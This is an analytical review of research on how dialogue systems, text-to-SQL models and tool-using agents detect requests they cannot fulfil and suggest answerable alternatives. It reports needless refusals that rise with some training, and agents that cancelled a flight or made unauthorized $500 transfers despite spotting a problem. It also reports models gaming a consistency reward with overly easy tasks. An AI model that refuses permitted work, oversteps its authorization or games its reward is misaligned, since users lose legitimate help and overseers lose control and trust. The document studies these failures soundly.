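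A classifier learns only what distinguishes its own intents from one another. It learns to use words such as "remind" and "wake" to separate reminders from alarms, but it never has to learn the difference between a reminder tied to a time and one tied to a place, because its training sentences include only the supported kind. It will therefore assign the bank request to the reminder intent with high confidence. Since that intent is correct, no confidence cutoff can catch the problem, and the system has to check the extracted details against what the function accepts. Even that check may pass when the action itself is unsupported, since only the developer's list shows that the assistant can set reminders but not share them.

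In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the older model Llama 2 to measure how much the closeness between supported and unsupported requests matters. When the two kinds of request came from different domains of CLINC150, such as travel and banking, the highest-probability score had an AUROC of about 0.9. When the researchers split the intents of Banking77 into 38 supported and 39 unsupported ones, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

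Li and colleagues' own method detects unsupported requests from the model's internal activations. The developer scores a sample of supported requests and sets the cutoff so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, exceed it and are wrongly flagged. This limits over-refusals as long as future supported requests resemble the sample, but it does not guarantee how many unsupported requests the detector will catch. In one comparison on Banking77, a simple classifier trained on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.96. In a further analysis of the split into 38 and 39 intents, the same kind of classifier scored only 0.45 and caught 4% of the unsupported requests. Li and colleagues note that the method's power depends on how well the unsupported examples used in development represent later ones, which may explain the difference.

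A distance-based detector did better on that split, with an AUROC of 0.70, but still caught only 18%. It also rejected practically all of 500 paraphrases of supported requests, so it was evidently responding to unfamiliar wording far more than to unsupported functions. In practice it would repeat the old parser's error of treating wording it couldn't interpret as a request the system couldn't fulfil.

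### Ambiguous and unanswerable database questions

A database interface has a list of tables and columns, called a schema, instead of a list of functions. A question may be unanswerable because no table or column covers its subject, or ambiguous because several columns could supply an answer. The system should tell the user when the data is missing, and ask which meaning they intended when the question is ambiguous. According to *Probing Ambiguity* (2026), ambiguity can come from the wording or from the design of the database, for example when two columns have names that mean the same thing. A question that is clear for one database may therefore be ambiguous for another.

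Language models that translate questions into SQL, the standard database query language, often produce a query that runs even when the database can't answer the question, so the user gets an ordinary-looking answer. *LatentRefusal* (2026) points out that the signs of an unanswerable question, such as one missing column, are easy to miss in a long schema.

In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 80 problem questions about a cancer database, ten in each of eight categories. With rules and examples in the prompt, the model detected nearly all the questions about missing columns, such as one asking for a protein's 3D structure. It detected only half of those about missing values, such as genes overexpressed in "Martian cancer tissues". The schema shows that there is a tissue column but not which tissues it contains. The model did worst on ambiguous columns,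 detecting at most three in ten. When asked for "the score for EGFR in lung cancer", it tended to pick one column that fit, although several hold scores. The correct response was always "unanswerable question", even for the ambiguous questions, so a model could score well and still give users the wrong reason.

Current models have the same weakness. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 1,800 flawed database questions and the 1,800 valid questions from which they were made. With an ordinary request for SQL, the models noticed 32% of the flaws on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, noticed 49%. When the prompt warned that the question might contain errors, the average rose to 67%. With that warning, the models noticed on average 92% of the flaws in questions that contradicted the schema, 59% in questions that needed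 something missing from it, and 24% in ambiguous questions. The most common failure was to fill the gap with an unsupported assumption. For example, a model asked about a "person with id 5" might take "person" to mean "actor" without saying so.

The warning also led the models to call about 17% of the valid questions invalid. Half the questions in the test were flawed, so 80% of the "invalid" verdicts were right. Saxer and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2023), who found that only 20% of the questions users put to a commercial product were problematic. At that rate, 1,000 questions would produce about 140 correct "invalid" verdicts and 139 false ones.

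Lin and colleagues also told the models outright that the question was flawed. Detection rose to 93%, but the models then wrote SQL for only 52% of the valid questions, and the largest Qwen3.5 model did so for fewer than 1%. Models varied widely in how often a warning led them to reject valid questions. With the milder warning, DeepSeek V3.2 caught 90% of the flaws but accepted only 44% of the valid questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview caught 71% and accepted 99%.

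## Recognising an impossible request when a language model has tools

A language model with tools can chain several tool calls, and it can answer many questions without any tool, so its developer cannot list everything it can do. To recognise an impossible request, the model has to work out that it could not fulfil the request either on its own or through any sequence of calls.

On each request, the model can answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information, or say that it can't do what the user wants. Suppose a user types "Remind me to pay the rent the day before it's due", and the model has tools to set a reminder for a given date, search the user's email, and send email. The lease is in the user's mailbox, so the model should look up the due date there and set the reminder. The table shows how each of the four responses can go wrong, and when it would be right.

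| Choice | How it goes wrong here | When it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | "Rent is usually due on the 1st, so pay the day before" is a guess, and sets no reminder | The user only wants to know what "due" means |
| Call a tool | The model calls "get_due_date", which does not exist, or sets a reminder for the 30th without looking up the date | The model searches the mailbox first |
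| Ask for information | "When is your rent due?", although the date is in the lease | The search finds no lease |
| Say it can't | "I can't set reminders" | The developer has removed the reminder tool |

If the developer has removed the reminder tool, the model may misuse another one, for instance by emailing the user a reminder immediately. The call succeeds, but the message arrives weeks early. (A later section covers models that promise a reminder without calling any tool.) The model's final answer may not show which error occurred. Soni points out in *ToolFailBench* that a model that never calls a needed tool can look much like one that calls it and ignores the result.

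### Invented and misused tools

In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) sorted faulty tool calls into four types. The model may choose an unrelated or non-existent tool, repeat a call it has already made, get the format wrong, or make up a value such as "the 30th". To provoke these errors, they altered tasks from an existing benchmark. In 348 tasks they replaced the tools with irrelevant ones, and in 262 they hid a detail the tool needed.

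Across these tasks and the 348 originals, an average of 8.3% of GPT-4o's calls were faulty, compared with 63.4% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.8% for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning on ordinary examples of tool use. Adding more such examples helped models complete tasks but did not reduce faulty calls. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the examples how to make correct calls, but not what to do when no correct call exists.

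They therefore gave the model two further actions, switching tools and talking to the user. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 tasks, 6,000 of them altered so that the tools did not fit or a detail was missing. A second round of training taught it to rank a correct call above either new action, and either new action above a faulty call. Llama's error rate fell to 14.6%. A model could lower this rate by making no calls, because the measure counts a task with no calls as free of errors, but the trained model also did better on the solvable tasks.

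More recent models seldom invent tools. Akash and Gupta, in *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, found no invented tools in 2,599 calls by five Anthropic models of the 4.x generation. Among six sizes of Qwen3, the 14-billion-parameter model had the highest rate, 1.87%, while the smallest and largest models invented none. They also added a program that checks each call against the list of tools and returns a "tool not found" message if the name is missing. Qwen3 models invented tools in 14 of 973 calls without this check and in none of 945 calls with it.

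Such a check cannot detect when a model misuses a real tool. A call that sets a reminder for the 30th uses a real tool and a real date, so only someone who has read the lease can tell that the date is wrong.

### What a model does when no tool fits

*ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether models notice a missing tool. It used 700 hand-annotated samples and required the model to judge whether a task was solvable, plan a solution, and work out which tool was missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 37.0. Most errors came from misjudging whether the task was solvable, and larger models did not always do better.

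The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark of tool use, has an "irrelevance" category in which none of the available tools fits the question. A model passes if it makes no call. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) object that this test ignores what the model does instead of making a call. A model with no weather tool could make up tomorrow's forecast and pass. The mismatches between questions and tools are also often obvious, such as a weather question put to a customer-service system.

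Ross and colleagues built a test of 3,652 questions around the four choices. They started from BFCL questions that need a tool, for example because the answer depends on current information or a database. A language model then wrote variants of these questions. In some, it removed a detail that the tool requires, so the model under test should ask for it. In others, it wrote a related question that the tool cannot answer, such as a request for a student's grades when the tool covers only student records. Answering directly is always wrong in this test, because the model under test cannot know the answer.

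The test gives the model four written replies, one for each choice, and records which reply the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows what three open models chose on the 1,295 impossible questions.

| Model | Says it can't | Calls a tool | Asks for information | Answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 1,030 | 115 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56 | 478 | 599 | 162 |
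| xLAM 7B | 164 | 314 | 568 | 249 |

Llama mostly called a tool that didn't fit. Qwen most often asked for more information, which is arguably worse for the user than an immediate "I can't", because the user supplies the detail and is no closer to an answer. A test that counts only tool calls would not detect this mistake. xLAM 7B scored 79.8% on BFCL's irrelevance questions, the best of the open models, but on the impossible questions in When2Call it said it couldn't help only 13% of the time.

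GPT-4o scored 83.8% on the irrelevance questions and 61.3% on a sample of 300 questions from When2Call, where it wrote its own replies and another model classified them. It tried to call a tool on 26% of the questions that came with no tools, but the sample had only 18 of those. These models are now old, and in 2025 Ross and colleagues already described scores on the irrelevance category as beginning to saturate.

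### Wrongly denied abilities

Training can make a model more likely to say "I can't", but the model may then say it when a tool would have worked. Ross and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The first learned from ordinary examples of tool use. The second also learned from correct replies to When2Call-style questions. The third had the ordinary training, then learned to prefer the right reply in pairs of right and wrong replies to such questions.

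| Training | Correct "I can't" (of 1,295) | "I can't" when a tool would work (of 1,295) | "I can't" when it should ask (of 1,062) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 218 | 7 | 18 |
| With correct replies added | 520 | 9 | 14 |
| With pairs of replies | 850 | 138 | 107 |

Adding correct replies more than doubled the correct denials, with almost no increase in needless ones. The pairs produced 330 more correct denials than that version, but also 222 more needless ones. Impossible questions make up 35% of this test. If they are rarer in a real product, most of the extra denials could be needless.

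Ross and colleagues still favor training on the pairs because that version did better on BFCL's separate test of calling the right tool correctly. It scored 62.5%, against 57.5% for the version trained on correct replies and 62.2% for the original. The two tests therefore give conflicting results about which version is too cautious. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, since the reply a model prefers among four written ones can differ from what it would write itself.

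A needless "I can't" is also harder for a user to detect than a failed call, because it leaves no error to look at.

### Removing the tool a task needs

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made impossible tasks by taking tools away from solvable ones, because a language model asked to write impossible questions may write some that can be answered. They ran GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks from four benchmarks, including BFCL, and deleted the tools that every successful run had used. Two annotators checked 283 of the resulting 1,036 tasks and found that 94.7% could not be done with the remaining tools.

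The researchers told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to reply with a stop signal if it was not. Averaged over the four benchmarks, GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. On the BFCL tasks alone, the rates ranged from 23.8% to 49.7%. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with many dependent steps, DeepSeek V4 Flash continued on 99.1%. Continuing also used 2.3 to 5 times as much text as stopping, which makes it more expensive.

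Some of these continuations may have been reasonable, since answering directly is the right choice when the model can do the task without tools. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases they had counted as completing an impossible task, and in 91 the model answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect the models had memorized answers from the public benchmarks. But the annotators had checked only whether another tool could do the job, not whether the model could do it unaided.

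The stop signal causes a similar problem. The largest Qwen3.5 model wrongly continued more often when it reasoned before answering (44.7%) than when it did not (40.0%), partly because, instead of stopping, it suggested outside services the user could try. A user might well prefer such suggestions to a bare refusal, as long as the model also made clear that it couldn't do the task itself. In the two smaller Qwen models tested this way, reasoning reduced wrong continuations by about 15 percentage points.

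Dividing the work between two models helped much more. A planner breaks the task into steps and identifies what each requires, and an executor carries out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B wrongly continued on 57.8% of the tasks when working alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of executor. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner detects a missing tool because it has to list the requirements first, whereas a model working alone often detects it only partway through. A planner that stopped every task would score 0%, so a developer who adopts this design should also measure how many possible tasks it stops.

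*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both errors together, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments such as travel booking and file management. Each pair consists of a possible task and a copy with one change that means the model should hold back. To pass, a model must act on the first and either refuse or ask a question on the second. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

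Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models, passed an average of 59.5% of pairs across all eight kinds of change. The table gives the share passed for the three kinds closest to the rent example.

| Model | A needed tool is missing | The user left out a detail | A listed tool fails when called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 69.4% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 57.9% | 63.7% |
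| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 60.5% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 43.8% | 62.3% |
| Mean of all 17 | 67% | 51% | 56% |

A missing tool was the easiest of the eight kinds to handle. Whenever Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Claude models in the table completed the possible task in one of these pairs, they also held back on the impossible one, so their only failures were on possible tasks. When a tool was listed but out of service, a model could find out only by calling it, and Gemini's score was about half as high. Each kind has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each pair once, so one pair changes a score by about three points. These models are also older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which Lin and colleagues tested on database questions.

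Averaged over all eight kinds, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the possible tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the impossible ones. Only Claude Opus 4.7 held back correctly more often (79.0%) than it acted correctly (76.5%). Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at holding back, so developers cannot assume that a more capable model will handle impossible requests better.

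A model can recognise a problem with a request and still take a harmful action, either before or after pointing the problem out. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a tool for verifying payments was missing, but still made unauthorized transfers of $500. The actions were simulated, but in real use, an explanation afterwards would not have reversed them.

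### Letting models set their own limits

In all these tests, researchers decided which requests were impossible, but Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, left that decision to the model. They asked each of five models to write tasks it could only just do and tasks it could not do, with a reason for each task it could not do. They then gave each model 400 of its own tasks of each kind, and it had to either do each task or reject it with a reason.

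A model's score is the share of tasks on which it kept to its original judgement and, when it rejected a task, gave the same reason as before. If it does 350 of the 400 tasks it called feasible, and rejects 250 of the other 400 for the reason it first gave, it scores 600 out of 800, or 75%. The highest score was 80%, which GPT-4o reached with one style of prompt and Mistral Large with another. Averaged over both styles, the five models scored between 71% and 78%.

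Only some of the tasks concerned inability in the sense used here. Others were impossible because they lacked context, were ambiguous, lay outside the period the model knew about, or were unethical, and rejecting an unethical task is a refusal. GPT-4o kept to its judgement 88% of the time on tasks that tested the limits of its skill and knowledge, but only 64% of the time on tasks that tested whether it had enough context.

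GPT-4o also confused a lack of context with a lack of ability. Sometimes it judged a task infeasible both times but gave a different kind of reason, and half of these mismatches were between those two reasons. It may therefore tell a user that it can't do a task when it only needs one more detail.

Kale and Nadadur also found that, on tasks about skill and knowledge, most models called tasks feasible when writing them and infeasible when attempting them much more often than the reverse. They call this overconfidence, but it compares two judgements by the model, and nobody established whether the model could have done the tasks. It may have overestimated its ability when writing them or underestimated it when attempting them. Their measure of balance shows the direction of the disagreements but not how common they are. If a model rejects one of 80 tasks it had called feasible and attempts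 none that it had called infeasible, it gets the maximum score of 1, just as it would if it rejected 40.

On tasks that lacked context, most models made the opposite error and answered tasks they had called impossible. They may not have underrated themselves, since a model can answer by guessing the missing facts. One such task, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was to fix a function with only the word "ERROR" as information. Any confident reply would count as doing the task.

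### Training a model to agree with itself

In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) trained models to judge their limits more consistently, using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The process starts from 100 example tasks, half feasible and half not, which the model wrote and people checked. The model then writes 50 to 60 new tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, and judges each one eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so if six of the eight are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. The researchers updated the model with these rewards and repeated the process up to 30 times.

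Models raised the reward without judging better by writing tasks that were too simple or needlessly complicated, or by using words that reliably produced agreement. Kale and Dhami therefore filtered out near-duplicates, badly formed text, and tasks with keywords such as "image" and "video". The models already knew well that they could handle only text, so they would have learned little from tasks involving other media. But because of this filter, the training largely skips limits on the kinds of output a system can produce, which users are likely to ask about.

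They first tested the results with the method from Line of Duty. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with its own earlier judgements rose from 33.6% to 43.1%. The reported gain of 28% is relative to the starting score. The absolute gain is 9.5 percentage points, and the model still contradicted itself more than half the time. Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 39.2% to 48.3%.

The second test used SelfAware, a set of questions that people had labeled answerable or unanswerable. Llama's F1 score rose from 56.1% to 63.1%, the reported 12% relative gain, and Qwen's rose from 62.2% to 68.3%. Kale and Dhami compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from rewarding agreement rather than from other parts of the training. They also list a temperature of 0 for the model's eight judgements, which means that it always chooses the most probable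 next word. The eight judgements should therefore be nearly identical, so the reward would vary little.

The reward depends only on agreement, so a model can score as well with a false belief about its limits as with a correct one. Suppose a model wrongly believes that it has no web search. If it judges "Find today's exchange rate" infeasible eight times out of eight, it receives the full reward. If it correctly says "feasible" five times out of eight, it receives only 0.625. When a model contradicts itself about the same task under the same conditions, at least one judgement must be wrong, but consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

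The SelfAware result is better evidence because it compares the model's judgements with labels that people supplied. But those labels are the same for every model, so they cannot show whether a model knows its own limits. A stable judgement can also be misleading. Late in training, Qwen wrote a task that called for code to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails, and classed it as infeasible. A model that can write ordinary code could probably do this, and the better reason to decline is that it would help someone steal personal data.

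Checking a limit requires something outside the model's own judgement: the list of working tools if the limit concerns a tool, or a scored attempt at the task if it concerns a skill. (A later section covers whether models can estimate their chance of success beforehand.)

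## Offering the user wording the system can process

When a system can't process a request, it can report the failure and also suggest something else to ask. The suggestion helps only if the system can process it and it still serves the user's aim. For example, if a phone assistant needs the words "set reminder" and the user wants to remember the rent, it could reply "Try 'set reminder rent tomorrow'". Suggesting "set timer" wouldn't help the user remember the rent, and suggesting "don't let me forget the rent" would fail for the same reason as the original request.

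*I Could've Asked That* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two conditions with an article about the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A. A user asks when the chain opened its first restaurant in Pennsylvania, but the article does not give the date. The table gives the paper's verdicts on five questions the system might suggest instead.

| Suggested question | Can the article answer it? | Is it relevant? |
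|---|---|---|
| "Which Chick-fil-A mentioned in the article is the closest to Pennsylvania?" | Yes | Yes |
| "Did the article mention the first Chick-fil-A restaurant in Pennsylvania?" | Yes | Yes |
| "When did Chick-fil-A open their first free-standing location?" | Yes | No |
| "Where is the first Chick-fil-A restaurant in Pennsylvania?" | No | Yes |
| "When were chicken sandwiches invented at Chick-fil-A?" | No | No |

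Relevance is an imperfect measure of whether a question serves the user's aim. Asking whether the article mentions the Pennsylvania restaurant counts as a success, but the answer, "no", doesn't help the user. Asking about the first free-standing location counts as irrelevant, even though the answer, 1967, at least shows that the Pennsylvania restaurant did not open before then.

If the system failed because it cannot do what the user asked, no suggestion can achieve everything the user wanted, so the system should present any suggestion as a substitute.

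### How Targeted Help builds a reply

In *Targeted Help for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2003), Hockey, Lemon and colleagues added suggestions to a system for commanding a simulated robotic helicopter by voice. The system runs two speech recognizers at once. The strict one considers only sentences the system's grammar allows, so it is accurate on those and fails on everything else. The looser one uses statistics about which words tend to follow one another, so it can transcribe sentences outside the grammar, but less accurately.

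If the strict recognizer produces a result, the system uses it and ignores the looser recognizer's output. If the strict one rejects the speech, the system tries to parse the looser one's output. Occasionally it parses, and the dialogue continues as normal. If it doesn't, the Targeted Help component checks for three faults that accounted for most of the failures in the transcripts Hockey and colleagues examined. If neither recognizer produces anything, the user gets a standard failure message.

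| Fault | Example | How the rules detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech cut off | The user says "search for the red car", but the recognizer receives "for the red car" | No sentence in the grammar begins with "for" |
| Unknown word | "Fly over to the hospital" | The looser recognizer knows "over", but the grammar does not |
| Known word in an unsupported combination | "Zoom in on the red car" | The grammar accepts "zoom in" only on its own |

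The reply can have up to three parts: what the system recognized, what was wrong with it, and what the user could say instead. To build the last part, the component picks out the words in the guess that the grammar covers and looks up a stored command that uses them. From "fly over to the hospital" it keeps "fly" and "hospital", and suggests "fly to the hospital". Reusing the user's words confirms that those words work and gives the user a pattern to copy. The component also tries to match the form of what the user said, suggesting a question if the user asked one and a command if they gave one. Otherwise, someone who asked a question might conclude that the system doesn't accept questions.

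The system can interpret all the examples it offers, so the user can rely on them to work, but they preserve the user's aim less reliably. Hockey and colleagues quote one reply to "fly between the hospital and the school" in which the system suggested "fly to the hospital", a different destination.

The diagnosis can also mislead users. "Zoom in on the red car" fails because the system cannot zoom in on a particular object, as Hockey and colleagues acknowledge. But the system would reply that it doesn't understand "zoom in" when used with "the red car". A user could reasonably take that as a wording failure and try "zoom to the red car" next.

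It may seem odd to make the user repeat "fly to the hospital" when the system has already worked it out. But the looser recognizer had little data to learn from, and its guesses were often wrong. A wrong guess in a help message wastes a few seconds, whereas a wrong guess treated as a command sends the helicopter to the wrong place. Hockey and colleagues also wanted novices to learn the grammar quickly, because the strict recognizer works best for people who stay within it. (The next section covers how such examples change the way people speak.)

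### Testing Targeted Help on novices

Hockey and colleagues tested the system on 20 people from Stanford University who had never used a spoken dialogue system. Nine received Targeted Help. The other eleven saw only the words "not recognized" when the system couldn't interpret what they said. Each person attempted five tasks, and the main comparison used the first and last, which both involved finding something and then landing somewhere. The researchers described the goals in language the system couldn't process, so that reading them aloud wouldn't work.

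| | With Targeted Help | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up on the first task | 11% | 27%, or 45% with two excluded users |
| Gave up, over all trials | 6% | 39% |
| Average time to finish | 290 seconds | 441 seconds |
| Verifiably completed the first task | 44% | 18% |
| Verifiably completed the last task | 89% | 40% |

The two excluded users had no help and gave up on every task. The 27% seems to be three people out of eleven, which leaves those two out of the count of people who gave up but keeps them in the total. Removing them from both would give three out of nine, or 33%. With everyone included, five of the eleven users without help gave up, compared with one of the nine who had help. Over the first and last tasks together, help had a statistically significant effect on giving up even without the two excluded users.

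The evidence on time is weaker. The averages cover people who said they had finished both tasks, whether or not they had. Hockey and colleagues present 290 and 441 seconds as the overall effect of help, but the midpoint of the two is the average they report for the first task, so these are probably first-task times. On the last task the gap was 94 seconds instead of about 150. The main effect of help on time was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and the reported statistics imply that this analysis included just 13 people. A stricter analysis, limited to tasks that the transcripts prove were complete, found a significant effect, but apparently included only five people.

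The experiment by Hockey and colleagues gives reasonable evidence that novices do better with a specific message than with a bare "not recognized". It leaves open whether either the diagnosis or the example alone would work as well as the two together.

### Choosing which example to offer

Offering help before users ask for it seems to matter. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (2005), Bohus and Rudnicky describe a telephone system for reserving conference rooms. They told participants that they could say "help" at any time, but people did so in only 7 of 226 sessions. Nobody discovered commands such as "what can I say?"

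This system could interpret "cancel reservation" but not "erase reservation", a wording failure that one example would fix. One of its ten replies to speech it couldn't interpret was a list of acceptable answers. After asking about room size, it might tell the caller to say "I want a small room", "I want a large room" or "I don't care". Such a list is easy to produce when the system has just asked a question with few possible answers. But most of the system's errors came from speech recognition, and the list doesn't help a caller who already said "I want a small room" and was misheard.

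A system has many more examples to choose from when the user takes the lead, as in the helicopter system. In *Ranking Help Message Candidates Based on Robust Grammar Verification Results*, Komatani, Ikeda and colleagues (2009) point out that Targeted Help gives the same advice again if the user repeats the same sentence. In their sightseeing system, a user might say "Tell me your recommending sites", which the grammar doesn't cover. The system suggests "Tell me the address of Kiyomizu Temple" as a way to get information on a site. If the user repeats the sentence, the system offers a different example, "Search shrines or museums", as a way to find sites to visit. Each message includes the purpose of its example, so the user can tell whether it fits.

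To choose, the system first scores how well the recognized words match each rule in its grammar. Words that match earn points, with more for long words and for words the recognizer is confident about. Missing, extra and substituted words lose points. In one example, a user asks for "a liaison of Koetsu-ji", a temple, and the recognizer returns "Tell me all Sakyo-ward Koetsu-ji". For the rule "Tell me (item) of (temple)", the calculation is:

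- "tell" and "me" match: 0.09 + 0.06
- "all" is extra: −0.04
- "Sakyo-ward" replaces the item: −0.11
- "of" is missing: −0.02
- "Koetsu-ji" matches: +0.18

The total is 0.16. The rule for finding facilities in a ward scores −0.24, mainly because a temple's name appears where the ward's name should be. The system therefore infers that the user wanted information about the temple, even though it did not recognize the word "liaison".

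A ranking program then combines this score with how recently the same rule ranked first and how well the user has matched that rule before. Someone who has already used a wording successfully probably doesn't need to hear it again, and the user's past success with a rule had the most influence on the ranking.

Komatani and colleagues tested the ranking on 1,349 utterances that the grammar didn't cover, recorded from 25 people. For each utterance, they marked five of the 23 to 28 possible messages as suitable, so picking at random would succeed about one time in five. Adding the history and other information to the grammar score made the top-ranked message suitable 11.7 percentage points more often, averaged over three subject areas. Because the researchers used recordings, they didn't find out whether better-ranked messages helped anyone finish a task.

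### Rewriting questions with a language model

These older systems suggest only sentences that their grammars accept, so the hard part is working out what the user wants. Language models, by contrast, can easily write another question on the same subject, but that question may be just as unanswerable as the original.

A prompt pattern from 2023 instructs a model, whenever it can't answer a question, to explain why and offer other wordings that it could answer. In the original example, a user asks ChatGPT for the meaning of life, and it suggests asking about philosophical perspectives on the meaning of life. This may work when the wording is the problem, but the prompt calls for another wording even when the model lacks the ability to do what the user asks. A chatbot without a scheduler might then suggest "Please set a reminder to pay the rent", which it couldn't do either.

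Zhao and colleagues tested whether models can do better when given the relevant document. They collected 4,332 questions about Wikipedia articles, news stories, Reddit posts and reviews, many of them unanswerable from the documents. The model had to identify each unanswerable question and make the smallest change that would make it answerable. A rewrite succeeded if a separately trained classifier classified it as answerable and it shared more than half of its named people, places and things with the original.

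With the best prompt for each model, GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the small model Llama 2 7B 12%. These figures include questions that the model failed to identify as unanswerable, so they understate how well it rewrites the ones it does identify. With the same prompt, GPT-4 succeeded on 53% of questions about news stories but only 9% of those about Reddit posts. All the models are now several generations old.

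Zhao and colleagues examined 100 rewritten questions that still couldn't be answered from the documents. In 62% of them, the model had only rephrased or repeated the original question. For example, "Which team won the most NFL Europe titles?" became "Who was the team that won the most NFL Europe titles?" Rephrasing doesn't help when the document lacks the information. Another 17% of the rewrites were irrelevant, and 14% copied a phrase from the document that resembled the question but didn't lead to an answer.

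A reworded question can also seem answerable from a document when it isn't. One document reported that 30.8% of people in St Albans exercise at least three times a week. GPT-4 suggested asking how often residents take part in sports and fitness activities, but the document gives no exercise frequency for the other 69.2%. Having the model reason step by step helped it detect unanswerable questions but did not reliably improve its rewrites.

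An unanswerable question is easier to rewrite when only one detail causes the problem. If a document covers USB but not USB-C, replacing "USB-C" with "USB" makes "When was USB-C developed?" answerable. When the whole question is the problem, the model has to find a different question, and its rewrites were less often answerable. But even replacing one word changes the subject, and someone who needs to know about USB-C may not care about USB.

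People also have to compromise when they reword questions. Zhao and colleagues had a person rewrite 100 unanswerable questions. In 44 cases, the person looked for the closest question that the document could answer. In the others, they corrected a mistaken assumption or made the question more general or more specific. "How many children does Jennifer Lawrence have?" became "Is Jennifer Lawrence expecting her first child?", and a "yes" would largely answer the original question. But a question about which major cities are on the Great Lakes became one about which states have jurisdiction over parts of the lakes. The answer to that would be of little use to someone who wants the cities.

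Models seem much better at rewriting a question when someone has already settled what the user means. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote questions that left out a necessary detail, such as which championship. A classifier classified between 64% and just over 86% of the rewrites as fully specified. But the prompt included the correct answers, so the models could infer which meaning to choose. A deployed system doesn't have those answers.

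### Suggestions based on what has worked before

A system can check its suggestions without a grammar if it keeps a record of which requests have succeeded. This is useful for retrieval systems, in which a language model answers from documents or databases that it searches. *Dynamic Contexts for Generating Suggestion Questions in RAG Based Conversational Systems* (Tayal and Tyagi, 2024) describes generating suggested questions for systems that search text by giving the model examples and passages chosen to suit each conversation. Suggesting questions is harder when the system uses tools, because answering one question may take several calls, and the result of each call isn't known in advance.

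*Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such systems. It distinguishes questions with "no workflow", which no sequence of tool calls could answer, from questions with "no knowledge", for which the calls run but find no data. In one example of the second kind, a user mistypes a year as 2042. The distinction determines what to suggest, because changing the year may be enough when there is no data, but a user whose question has no workflow needs a different kind of question. Mays drew a similar distinction in 1980 between a database's structure and its current contents.

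The method works as follows:

1. A language model replaces the specific values in the failed question with labels, so "September 2021" becomes "[timespan]". What remains shows what kind of work the question requires.
2. The program finds up to five similar past questions that the system answered and up to five for which it had no workflow, each with an explanation. If nearly identical questions had different outcomes, it goes by the majority.
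3. The model uses these examples to write a new question that the system should be able to answer, still with labels in place of values.
4. The model fills in the values from the user's question. If one of them caused the failure, it uses an alternative that a tool returned, or failing that, an example value supplied by the tool.

The system runs each past question, and the model reads the full record of tool calls and results to decide whether the question was answerable, so nobody has to label the questions by hand. Judging this afterward is easier than predicting it, since the record shows what happened.

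Spaeh and colleagues tested the method on real users' questions, with three business assistants built on GPT-4o. Two handled invoices and differed only in whether they could run Python code for calculations. Both were given the same 2,029 questions, most of which failed on both because people had originally put them to other assistants. The one without Python could answer 391, and the one with Python could answer 488. A suggestion could therefore be right for one of these assistants and wrong for the other.

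For comparison, the researchers had the model write suggestions from instructions and a fixed set of examples. These suggestions stayed close to the user's question but were often unanswerable, especially with the third assistant, which handled orders. Choosing relevant examples from the record instead made the suggestions more often answerable and at least as close to the user's question. On one of the invoice assistants, about 500 past questions were enough for a clear improvement. The same model wrote both the checked and unchecked suggestions, so this is the most direct comparison of the two, and it favors checking.

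However, some suggestions failed even when another version of the method reused the closest question that the system had already answered, changing only the values. They failed because the assistant didn't answer difficult questions consistently. GROUNDER, the template-based database system, avoids this problem because ordinary code answers the questions it suggests. The surest check would be to run a suggestion before showing it. That is practical for a question about invoices, but not for a request such as "pay my rent", because the trial run would make the payment.

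The evidence that these suggestions preserve the user's aim is weaker. Spaeh and colleagues measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the original and suggested questions' meanings, and did not ask users. In one example, the assistant without Python can't calculate the average number of days by which payments were late, so the system suggests asking for the total number of invoices paid late. The questions look alike, but the count would mislead a company with a few very late invoices, or many slightly late ones, about how serious its delays are.

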